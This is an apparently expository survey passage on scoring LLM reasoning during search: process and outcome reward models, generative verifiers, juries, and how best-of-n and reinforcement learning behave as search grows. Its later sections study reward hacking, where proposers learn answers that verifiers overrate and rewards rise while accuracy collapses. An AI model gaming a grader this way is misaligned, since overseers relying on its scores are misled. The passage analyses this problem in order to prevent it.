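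The main verifier uses eight continuations per step and the hard label, because that label fits an ordinary language-model training program with two special tokens, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential". In a comparison with 160 hand-labelled steps, the hard label agreed with people 86 per cent of the time when a large completer wrote four continuations, but agreement fell with more continuations. This can happen because each extra attempt gives the completer another chance to reach the right answer after a bad step. If that chance is 10 per cent, at least one of four attempts will succeed 34 per cent of the time, and at least one of eight will succeed 57 per cent of the time. The soft label gets closer to human judgement as the number of continuations grows, but verifiers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

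### Sound steps and promising steps

The term *process reward model* has two meanings, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. The score can estimate either whether a step is correct or whether the solution so far will lead to the right answer. The training labels determine which of these the verifier learns to estimate, since the loss can be the same for both.

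The choice of what the verifier scores has the largest effect when a search, such as beam search, uses the scores before the solutions are finished. Every legal move in the 24 puzzle is sound, so a verifier that scored only soundness would give 8 − 6 = 2 as high a score as 2 × 6 = 12, and those scores would not lead the search to drop the first move. A verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels should give that move a low score, much as the model should answer "impossible" when given the value prompt in Tree of Thoughts.

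A promising step can also be unsound. One of Math-Shepherd's examples, from a Hungarian school-leaving exam, asks for the thirteenth term of an arithmetic sequence. The sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The chosen solution, as Wang and colleagues print it, gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30*d*, where *d* is the difference between neighbouring terms. The correct sum is 108 + 15*d*. The error doesn't affect the answer, because the six-term and seven-term sums can be equal only if the seventh term, 18 + 6*d*, is zero. That gives *d* = −3 and the correct thirteenth term, −18.

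The verifier gave the faulty step 0.85, which is reasonable as an estimate of whether the solution will reach the right answer but too high as an estimate of whether the step is correct. One example can't show that the labels caused the high score, since a verifier trained on human labels might also have scored the step highly. But training on Math-Shepherd's labels does little to teach a verifier to penalise errors that don't affect the answer.

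Labels from continuations need a final answer that a program can check, which a proof usually doesn't have. Proof steps can be labeled for soundness instead, but those labels don't help a search choose among valid moves.

### From step scores to a single score

A process reward model scores each step separately, so the code needs a rule for combining the scores before it can compare two solutions. Suppose solution A has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.95, and solution B has 0.7 for all four steps.

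| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Solution returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores | 0.23 | 0.24 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| Average score | 0.76 | 0.70 | A |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.70 | A |

The verifier has the same weights and inputs in every row, so the rule alone determines which solution the search returns. Part of the criterion is therefore in the code. Taking the lowest score penalises a solution for its weakest step, while averaging lets strong steps make up for a weak one. Multiplying the scores also penalises length. If B had a fifth step with a score of 0.7, its product would fall to 0.17 and the search would return A. Lightman and colleagues mention this slight bias against solutions with more steps but use the product anyway.

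The choice of rule depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If each score is the probability that the solution so far will reach the right answer, the last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same doubt several times. Under this second reading, solution A looked doubtful after its third step and then recovered.

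Implementations don't follow this logic closely. Math-Shepherd's scores estimate potential, but its code takes the lowest one. Gadetsky and colleagues train their verifier to judge correctness, but their code takes the last score. The measured differences in accuracy have been small. In Gadetsky and colleagues' tests with four proposers, the last score and the product gave average accuracies within one percentage point of each other. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the product gave an accuracy of 78.2 per cent and the lowest score gave 77.6 per cent.

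Those two figures count neutral steps as positive. Lightman and colleagues also tried counting them as negative, which requires no retraining because the verifier produces a separate probability for each label. If the labellers followed their instructions, this changes the criterion from "every step is sound" to "every step is sound and makes progress". Accuracy on MATH hardly changed, at 77.4 per cent using the product of the step scores and 77.8 per cent using the lowest score. Accuracy measures only whether the final answers are right, so it can't show whether the chosen solutions became more direct.

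### Verifiers that write a review first

The verifiers described so far output numbers. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, train a verifier to answer in words. In the simplest version, every training example ends with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the target is "Yes" for right solutions and "No" for wrong ones. The score is the probability of "Yes". The code reads it as it would for a prompted yes-or-no scorer, but here the weights have been trained on the labels.

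A second version writes a step-by-step review before the final "Yes" or "No". The code samples 32 reviews of the same solution and averages the probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i),$$

where *x* is the problem, *y* the solution, $v_i$ one of the reviews and *K* = 32.

One example shows how written reviews can help a verifier. A man cancels a $60 cable package, then subscribes to Netflix for $10 and to a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20 per cent discount. The proposed solution treats $10 as the price of both bundled services together, so it prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that he saves $42 instead of $34. An ordinary verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The verifier with written reviews correctly calculated that the bundle costs $16, and its average score was 0.0015.

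Zhang and colleagues trained this version to imitate reviews written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. To improve the reviews, they showed Gemini a reference solution with the correct final answer next to the solution under review, then removed the reference from the training examples. They kept a review only if its verdict matched the solution's label. This filter checks only the verdict, so a review that invents a fault in a wrong solution can pass.

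DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, addresses that problem for mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, could not label proofs by their final answers, so mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs on a rubric. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally correct proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. The verifier reads the problem, the proof and the rubric, writes a list of faults and gives a score. Reinforcement learning rewards it for scores close to the expert's. With *s* for the expert's score and *s*′ for the verifier's, the reward is

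$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A verifier could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing faults that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's reviews and trained a meta-verifier on those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the score, and the verifier's reward becomes $R_{\text{score}}$ multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade. The meta-verifier's average grade for reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. That improvement depends on how reliably the meta-verifier grades.

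The starting level of 0.85 suggests that rewarding correct scores had already produced mostly faithful reviews. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related effect, in which a verifier rewarded only for its verdict on the whole solution also gets better at judging individual steps in its written reasoning. The paper's explanation requires that the correctness of the steps determine the outcome and that the verifier need its written reasoning to predict that outcome.

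Unlike best-of-n, DeepSeek's search uses the text of the reviews as well as their scores. For each problem, the model writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times. In every round, the code picks the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its reviews, preferring reviews that found a fault. The model then writes a corrected proof for each proof-review pair, up to 512 in a round. The search stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 reviews. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad this way, according to the experts who marked its proofs. It uses the same weights to write and review proofs, so this is self-evaluation by a model trained for the task.

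### Training without labels

The last two rounds of DeepSeek's training used no human labelling. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many reviews, the meta-verifier checked the faults they listed, and the code assigned a label if enough reviews agreed. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that other groups get labels from formal verification tools. It also explains that any learned verifier is limited because it predicts whether a step is right, whereas a programmatic check establishes it.

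Gadetsky and colleagues use the solutions in PRM800K without their labels or any answer checks. A general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, served as both the judge and the starting point for the verifier. The judge's prompt asks for "+" after a mathematically correct step and "-" after an incorrect or logically flawed one. The code fills in a possible set of marks and computes their probability under the judge model, rather than having the judge generate its own marks.

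A set of marks amounts to a guess about where the first error is. For a solution with *T* steps, let *j* be the guessed position, with *j* = *T* + 1 meaning that there is no error. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a "+" and a "-" after step *t*, the score of the guess is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+,$$

and the first term drops out when the guess is "no error". Suppose a solution has three steps, and the judge's probabilities of "+" are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. An error at step 3 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50, no error has 0.22, an error at step 2 has 0.18 and an error at step 1 has 0.10. The best guess is step 3.

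Training uses about 13 solutions at a time. The verifier predicts an error position for each one, the code combines all the solutions and marks into a single text, and the judge's probabilities for the whole text become the reward. The marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones, which tends to make the judgements more reliable. But the score can also be high whenever the marks follow a simple pattern, such as no errors anywhere or an error in the first step of every solution. To prevent this, Gadetsky and colleagues add a penalty when more than about three quarters of a batch fall into these extreme categories.

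The finished verifier found first errors better than the judge did when marking solutions one at a time. When choosing among eight answers, it was 60.1 per cent accurate, against 60.0 per cent for a verifier trained with the human labels on the same data. All ten verifiers in that comparison scored between 60.0 and 60.8 per cent, and a perfect selector would have scored 69.1, so the test hardly separates them.

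Nobody labelled the steps, but the judge's prompt contained a written criterion. Training encoded that criterion, as Qwen applied it, in the verifier's weights. The same procedure could in principle start from a different instruction, but Gadetsky and colleagues tried only this one.

### What the verifier still reads

Like the notation $s_w(y; x)$, the formal definitions of outcome and process models include the problem as an input but not the criterion. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes an outcome model as $\mathrm{ORM}(q, x)$ and a process model as $\mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$, where *q* is the question, *x* the response, $x_{1:t-1}$ the steps so far and $x_t$ the step under review.

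The verifier needs the problem as input because a label of 1 means "right for this problem". When it trains on thousands of problems with different answers, it has to use the problem to predict the labels, and this ability can extend beyond the training data. Lightman and colleagues tested their process model on recent school exams by using it to choose among 100 solutions per question. In chemistry its choices were right 80 per cent of the time, against 71.7 per cent for a majority vote, although all its step labels came from mathematics.

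Training sets most of the rest of the objective through the verifier's weights, which determine what counts as an error and how much a minor gap lowers the score. The weights also reflect the kind of solutions the verifier was trained on. A verifier trained on PRM800K was worse at judging solutions from open-source models than one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions.

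Some trained verifiers receive a criterion in their input. The generative verifier is given "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after every solution, and Gadetsky's verifier is given the judge's instructions. But each verifier's text was the same in every training example, so the verifier could match its labels without using the text, and the training doesn't show what would happen if an engineer changed it. Only instructable reward models are trained on many different criteria.

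DeepSeekMath-V2 is a partial exception. The same weights grade proofs under one rubric and reviews of proofs under another, depending on the prompt. Experts supplied training scores for both.

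## Which kind of scorer judges reasoning better, and does it hold up as the search grows?

Changing a scorer's criterion, whether through a prompt or through labels, achieves little if the scorer can't recognise reasoning that meets it. Most tests of scorers measure how well they judge correctness, because that criterion has answer keys. These tests show what each design can do under favourable conditions.

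### How accurate does a scorer need to be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, studied this question with a simulated scorer whose accuracy they could set. Their proposer was CodeLlama-13B, a small open model for writing code. It had to translate questions from two public collections, Spider and Bird, into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and to solve GSM8K word problems by writing Python programs.

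The paper compared three selection rules. Best-of-n, which it calls re-ranking, scored a few finished programs and returned the best one. Iterative correction took the best program, had the proposer revise it, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. Tree search built a program one clause or line at a time. It scored each partial program by having the proposer finish it several times and taking the highest score among the finished versions.

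The simulated scorer used the right answer to compute each program's correct score *s*, between 0 and 1. It returned *s* with probability τ and 1 − *s* otherwise, which turns the best possible score into the worst. At τ = 0.9, about one score in ten was flipped this way.

Best-of-n improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than both best-of-n and iterative correction when τ was 0.8 or lower, and began to beat them only at 0.9. Iterative correction was usually no better than best-of-n until the scorer was perfect.

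The way the tree scores partial programs helps to explain the threshold. Suppose a partial program is a dead end, and the proposer finishes it five times. All five versions are wrong, but the dead end still gets a top score if the code flips even one of the five. The chance of that is

$$1-\tau^5,$$

which is 67 per cent at τ = 0.8 and 41 per cent at τ = 0.9. Best-of-n is exposed to such mistakes only once, when it picks the winner. The tree is exposed to them at every step, and Chen and colleagues observed that it tends to commit to a wrong branch once that branch has a high score.

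The 90 per cent figure is specific to this set-up, which used one small proposer, a few samples and random errors. Real scorers tend to repeat the same mistake on similar answers, so a real scorer with 90 per cent accuracy could do better or worse than the simulated one. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other rules, mainly because it had to finish many partial programs.

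### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

Chen and colleagues then replaced the simulation with real scorers. They asked each model whether a program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Some models received only a prompt with one worked example. Others were fine-tuned on correct programs and on wrong ones that the proposer had written. These fine-tuned models judged whole programs, so they are outcome reward models, not process reward models.

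The table gives their pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Scorer | Spider | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, prompted | 58.2 | 49.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted | 67.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, prompted | 76.5 | 76.2 |

The first two rows give the most direct comparison, because both scorers started from the same weights. Training added 11.5 points on Spider and 12.7 on Bird. But GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable model, did better than the fine-tuned scorer without any training for the task. In 2024, an engineer could raise accuracy either by training a small model or by prompting a better one, but neither approach came close to 90 per cent on SQL. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-4-Turbo reached 93.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues had no fine-tuned scorer to compare it with there, because the GSM8K training problems do not include Python programs.

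The scorers were weak enough that searching with either one gave worse results than not searching. The proposer answered 62.3 per cent of Spider questions correctly when it wrote only its most likely program. Best-of-n answered 57.5 per cent correctly with the prompted CodeLlama-13B as scorer and 61.5 per cent with the fine-tuned one.

Giving the scorers more information helped more than training them. CodeLlama-13B often gave the higher score to queries that could not run. Chen and colleagues therefore ran each query, scored it 0 if it failed, and otherwise showed the scorer the first rows of its output. On Spider, the prompted CodeLlama-13B rose from 58.2 to 83.6 per cent, the fine-tuned version from 69.7 to 88.5, and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 67.0 to 90.0. With the improved fine-tuned scorer, best-of-n answered 70.3 per cent of the questions correctly, close to the 71.0 it reached with a perfect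 scorer. Tree search answered 67.5 per cent correctly, well short of the 76.2 it reached with a perfect scorer.

On 37 Spider questions, best-of-n returned a correct query and iterative correction did not, although both used the same improved scorer. Scoring errors caused 29 of these failures. In 15 of the 29, iterative correction had already found a correct query but replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

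### Finding the first error

Best-of-n needs to know only which answer is better. A process reward model also has to judge the steps, and the usual test of that skill is ProcessBench, a set of step-by-step solutions in which people have marked the first mistake. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the model must either name the earliest error or conclude that there is none. The benchmark measures accuracy separately on flawed and flawless solutions, and combines the two figures with a harmonic mean, called the F1 score:

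$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of *a*, the accuracy on flawed solutions, and *b*, the accuracy on flawless ones, so a scorer that approves of everything gets a low score. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, a prompted Qwen2.5-Math-72B passed 97.3 per cent of the flawless solutions but located the first mistake in only 19.5 per cent of the flawed ones. Its F1 score was 32.5, whereas the arithmetic mean of the two accuracies is 58.4.

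The next table gives F1 scores averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench. Scores for the large prompted models come from *GPRM* (2026), and those for the 8-billion-parameter model from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). The other two come from Gadetsky and colleagues, whose verifier learned from a prompted judge instead of labels.

| Scorer | Design | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
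| o1-mini | Prompted | 88 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted | 61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Prompted | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Prompted, as Gadetsky's judge | 37 |
| Gadetsky's verifier, from the same 14B model | Trained on the judge's scores | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on whole-answer labels, maths data | 45 |
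| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on whole-answer labels, Skywork data | 24 |

Prompted scorers fill the top of the table and much of the middle. The highest score went to o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. Its lead over GPT-4o is larger than any gain from training in the table, but the two models differ in too many ways to say how much of that lead comes from the extra reasoning. The prompted models are about two years old, and the table leaves out the best verifiers trained on human step labels. Gadetsky and colleagues concede that those verifiers may locate errors better than theirs does.

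The last two rows differ mainly in their training data. The model trained on one collection learned enough about mathematical errors to score 45, while the model trained on the other scored 24. A trained verifier can therefore score well below a prompted model when its labels cover the wrong material.

Gadetsky's verifier and its judge are the most informative pair because both started from the same weights and used the same criterion. The verifier gained 8.5 points on the easiest problems and about 13 on the two hardest sets. It surpassed the judge because it learned from scores the judge gave to whole batches of solutions, whereas the judge in the table scored each solution by itself.

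ProcessBench also tests whether a verifier can classify steps as correct or incorrect, which many searches don't need. As *LSR-Ben* (2026) points out, a numerical score doesn't directly show whether a step is correct. Researchers have to choose a cut-off, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* uses whichever method and cut-off gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part of the benchmark. Best-of-n needs no cut-off, since it only compares scores. This may be one reason why Gadetsky's verifier matched verifiers trained on human labels when choosing among eight answers, despite its modest ability to find errors. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a scorer's direct accuracy is an incomplete guide to its usefulness.

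Overlap between training and test data can also distort such comparisons. PRMBench, another test of step-level judgement, is built from PRM800K, the large set of human step labels. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* therefore leaves out every verifier trained on PRM800K when it uses that test. Prompted models have a similar problem, but it is harder to detect because their developers rarely publish the full training data.

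### Choosing among finished answers

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared both kinds of scorer on the same candidates. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and each method picked one. The prompted scorer was one model that graded each solution from 0 to 10 in a single call. The trained verifiers were two process reward models of different sizes, an outcome reward model, and a verifier that reasons in words. Liu also included a majority vote and a "jury" of four models from different developers. Each juror solved the problem without seeing the candidates, and the jury method picked the candidate whose answer the most jurors had reached.

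The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among samples of one model | 95.2 | 33.3 |
| One prompted model grading its own solutions | 93.2 | 26.3 |
| Process reward model, 7B | 92.8 | 29.3 |
| Process reward model, 72B | 94.6 | 32.3 |
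| Outcome reward model, 72B | 95.6 | 30.3 |
| Reasoning verifier, 14B | 93.6 | 26.8 |
| Jury of four models | 96.6 | 35.9 |
| Perfect selector | 98.6 | 53.0 |

The prompted scorer was among the weakest methods on both sets. But a simple majority vote also beat three of the four trained verifiers on MATH-500 and all four on GPQA. Those verifiers were trained on mathematics, so Liu takes their GPQA results as evidence that they transfer poorly to other subjects. On GPQA, the reasoning verifier's scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Kwok and colleagues likewise say that training data limits trained reward models, which often fail in new domains.

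The jury's leads over the outcome model on MATH-500, and over the majority vote and the larger process reward model on GPQA, were not statistically significant. Liu also used two sets from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but each has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the result by more than three percentage points.

The prompted scorer in this comparison was also simple. It read each solution once and gave it a whole-number grade, the method that produced so many ties for Kwok and colleagues. The model was also grading its own work, so it was likely to miss its own errors. The result is good evidence against that setup, but it doesn't show how well a stronger model would have done by averaging many readings of another model's solutions.

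Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable case of transfer in *AgentV-RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason before it answers, to check a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the final answer, running Python code where that helped. The training and most of the tests were in mathematics, but the trained model also beat the untrained Qwen3-4B on other tasks. It scored 70.9 per cent against 57.1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 66 against 40 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Training a model to carry out a checking procedure may transfer better than training it to output a number, although one verifier is weak evidence for a general rule.

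### What a jury can and can't measure

The jury did best in Liu's tests, but it differs from both prompted self-evaluation and trained process reward models. The jurors solve the problem themselves instead of scoring reasoning, and a candidate's score is the number of jurors who agree with its answer. This works because jurors who get the problem wrong usually give different answers from one another.

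Agreement fails when the models make the same mistake. Liu gives a formula for the chance that a panel of *M* models agrees unanimously on a wrong answer. Let *a* be the models' average accuracy and ρ the correlation between their errors. Let *s* be the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the particular wrong answer that the others also tend to give. With *k* = 1/ρ − 1,

$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}.$$

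The product is the chance that all *M* models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the chance that they then all choose the common wrong answer. If four models are each right half the time, with *s* = 0.5 and independent errors, all four are wrong about 6 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 27 per cent, and the floor rises from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent. Liu measured average correlations of 0.68 between samples of a single model and 0.47 between models from different developers, so using different developers reduced the correlation but left much of it in place.

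On six of the 198 GPQA questions, every model on the panel gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Two of those answers were correct, but the automatic marking rejected their format. On one of the other four questions, the models gave a chemical energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. The models all followed the same textbook habit, so a vote among them could not have revealed the mistake.

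The same problem affects a panel of prompted scorers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that asking more language-model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges share a blind spot. Suppose each judge independently has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a particular wrong answer. A majority of three judges would accept it 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine would accept it 73 per cent of the time.

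A jury is also much harder to retarget than either kind of scorer, because it measures whether a candidate's final answer matches the answers that other models reach. If the search should now prefer short solutions, the jury can't distinguish them from long ones that reach the same answer, so an engineer would have to add a separate scorer for length. Liu's jury is evidence that agreement is a good sign of correctness, but it doesn't show how best to judge anything else.

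### Why a larger search can find worse answers

With more samples, the proposer is more likely to write a correct answer, but also more likely to write a wrong one that the scorer overrates. Best-of-n returns whichever answer scores highest.

Let *p* be the probability that a sampled answer is right, and ε the probability that it is a wrong answer that scores above every right one. All other answers are wrong and score below the right ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the *n* samples include at least one right answer and none of the overrated ones, which has probability

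$$(1-\varepsilon)^n-(1-\varepsilon-p)^n.$$

With *p* = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the results are as follows.

| Number of samples | Chance of returning a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

This scorer ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one about 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet with enough samples the search returns wrong answers more often than right ones, because its result depends increasingly on the few highest-scoring answers. If the highest-scoring answer that the proposer can write is wrong, a large enough search will almost certainly return it.

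A rule that stops at the first acceptable answer behaves differently. Suppose the scorer only accepts or rejects, accepting right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. If the search keeps sampling until the scorer accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the ceiling is 90 per cent for a proposer that is right half the time, but 50 per cent for one that is right one time in ten. More sampling brings the search closer to the ceiling but can't raise it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested an estimate of the gain from such resampling, computed from one round of verification, on 144 pairings of a solver with a verifier. The estimate predicted the real gains well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

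Both calculations assume that the scorer's error rates stay fixed. But according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, wrong answers from stronger proposers pass a fixed check more often. An engineer who upgrades the proposer and keeps the old scorer should therefore measure the scorer's error rates again, as the paper advises.

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang and colleagues compared scorers on MATH-500 using best-of-n with 32, 64 and 128 samples, and gave every scorer the same candidates. The table shows some of their results, in per cent correct.

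| Scorer | Design | 32 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompted | 53.0 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | Prompted | 70.0 | 72.6 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | Outcome reward model | 54.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | Process reward model | 66.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 65.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Process reward model | 38.8 | 36.0 | 33.8 |
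| Agentic Verifier, from Qwen3-4B | Trained to check with tools | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 |

Knowing that a scorer is a trained verifier helps little in predicting how it will perform as the search grows, because trained verifiers account for both the largest gain and the largest loss. EurusPRM-Stage1 lost five points between 32 and 128 samples, and fell from 70.0 to 62.5 per cent on GSM8K. A second version of the same verifier also declined on both sets. The new verifier improved as the search grew, though it wrote about three times as much text per check as the base model it started from.

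The five prompted models in the full comparison changed by between −2.0 and +3.2 points on MATH-500. This is some evidence that they don't collapse over this range, but the range is only a fourfold increase in search size. In the worked example above, an increase from 25 samples to 100 would have revealed almost no problem.

Gadetsky and colleagues went further, using their trained verifier on up to 256 samples. With Llama-3.2-1B as the proposer, average accuracy on three mathematical benchmarks rose from 14.6 per cent with one sample to 31.7 per cent with 256. Several independent beam searches run in parallel gave the best results, beating a majority vote by 6.9 points. With larger proposers, the majority vote was hard to beat, and the beam searches made results worse. Gadetsky and colleagues did not report the same test for the prompted judge that supplied the verifier's criterion.

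### What happens when training optimises the score

Best-of-n can only choose among answers the proposer already generates. Reinforcement learning can use the same scores to train the proposer to generate more of whatever scores well. This exploits the scorer's errors far more than choosing among a few hundred samples does, because the proposer learns to generate answers the scorer overrates.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of this problem to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). A reward model is a proxy for what people want. Gao and his colleagues found that when training keeps raising the proxy's score, quality by the true standard eventually falls. Larger reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes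 a target.

Tiwari and colleagues tested process reward models in the same way. They trained a proposer with 1.5 billion weights on AIME problems, using only the verifier's score as the reward. With one verifier, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the proposer never solved more than 3 to 4 per cent of the problems. With another, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. Overall, they report that rewards passed 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 per cent.

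The rewards rose almost to the maximum without a matching gain in accuracy, so anyone who watched only the rewards would have thought training was going very well. The low accuracy itself isn't surprising, since these problems are very hard for so small a model. The experiment covers two verifiers and one small proposer, so it can't show how often rewards rise without accuracy with larger models.

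Gadetsky and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained two verifiers with the same architecture on the same solutions, one with human step labels and one without labels, and used each as a reward for training a proposer. When the proposer was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed within 50 iterations with the label-trained verifier but ran to the end without signs of over-optimisation with the label-free one. When the proposer was Qwen2.5-7B, both verifiers eventually failed.

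The unlabelled verifier learned its criterion from a prompted judge, so it is the closest these studies come to testing prompted criteria under heavy optimisation. But it is a separate model, and Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained why it held up better. None of these studies measures how quality changes as a search or training run optimises harder against a prompted scorer itself. There is no obvious reason to expect a prompted scorer to be immune to that pressure, since its score is also a proxy, and the worked example applies to any scorer that overrates even a few wrong answers.

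### Should a search maximise a grade at all?

These results support a general argument against building a system to maximise a grader's output. A wrong answer with a perfect grade meets such a system's objective as well as a right one does. As the system becomes more capable, it gets better at finding such answers, and improving the grader only postpones the problem. To be safe against an unlimited search, the grader would have to be right about every answer the search could reach, not just the answers that people usually write.

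One reply is that real searches are limited, which helps protect them from a flawed scorer. A proposer that has learned to solve problems mostly writes ordinary attempts, so a search of 50 samples may never include the rare wrong answer that the scorer would grade highly. In the worked example, the same flawed scorer raises accuracy from 10 to 95 per cent with 50 samples but ruins a search of 1,000. On this view, a grade is a reasonable way to choose among a modest number of sensible candidates, and the danger comes from trying to maximise it.

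Engineers can also use evidence that is independent of the scorer. Running the SQL queries improved the prompted CodeLlama-13B more than twice as much as fine-tuning did. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Gadetsky and colleagues mixed the verifier's scores with a check of the final answer on 10 per cent of the data. This did not always prevent over-optimisation, and training could still go wrong with human-labelled verifiers.

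The reply works best for correctness, because an engineer with an answer key can plot accuracy against the number of samples and stop near the peak. For a criterion such as elegance, there is no answer key, and the scores may be the only measurement available. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry about training loops in which models also supply the tasks and the rewards. The parts of the loop may adapt to one another while performance under independent criteria stagnates or declines. Someone who gives a scorer a new criterion therefore needs at least a small set of human judgements on it, if only to find out how large a search the scorer can support.

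## Which part of the system decides the answer the search returns?

Giving the scorer a new criterion changes only one part of the search. The returned answer still depends on what the proposer writes and how the code chooses among the candidates. For best-of-n, a short calculation shows how much each part contributes.

### How far a new scorer can move the answer

Suppose the proposer writes *n* answers independently, and let *F*(*s*) be the chance that a single answer scores at most *s*. All *n* answers score at most *s* with probability $F(s)^n$. Write $F(s^-)$ for the chance that a single answer scores strictly below *s*, so that all *n* fall below *s* with probability $F(s^-)^n$. The best score is exactly *s* when every answer scores at most *s* but not all of them score below it, so

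$$P(\text{best score} = s) = F(s)^n - F(s^-)^n.$$

Suppose the proposer answers a problem with A with probability 0.90, B with probability 0.09 and C with probability 0.01, and the scorer initially ranks A above B and B above C. With 16 samples, the search practically always returns A, because it returns another answer only if none of the samples is A.

Now the engineer reverses the criterion, so that C is best and A is worst. The search returns A only if all 16 samples are A, which has probability $0.90^{16}$, or 18.5 per cent. It returns B with probability $0.99^{16} - 0.90^{16}$, or 66.6 per cent, and C with probability $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or 14.9 per cent. The table gives the corresponding percentages for other numbers of samples.

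| Samples | Returns A | Returns B | Returns C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 30.4 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 66.6 | 14.9 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 52.4 | 47.4 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 92.4 |

The scorer applies its new criterion perfectly in every row, but with 16 samples the search returns C, the top-scoring answer, only about one time in seven. It needs 69 samples for an even chance of returning C. By Turner and Tadepalli's definition, the search with 16 samples is retargetable from A to the pair B and C, because reversing the criterion reverses which side it returns more often. It isn't retargetable from the pair A and B to C, because it returns A or B more often than C under both criteria. With 69 samples it becomes retargetable from A and B to C as well, even though the scorer hasn't changed.

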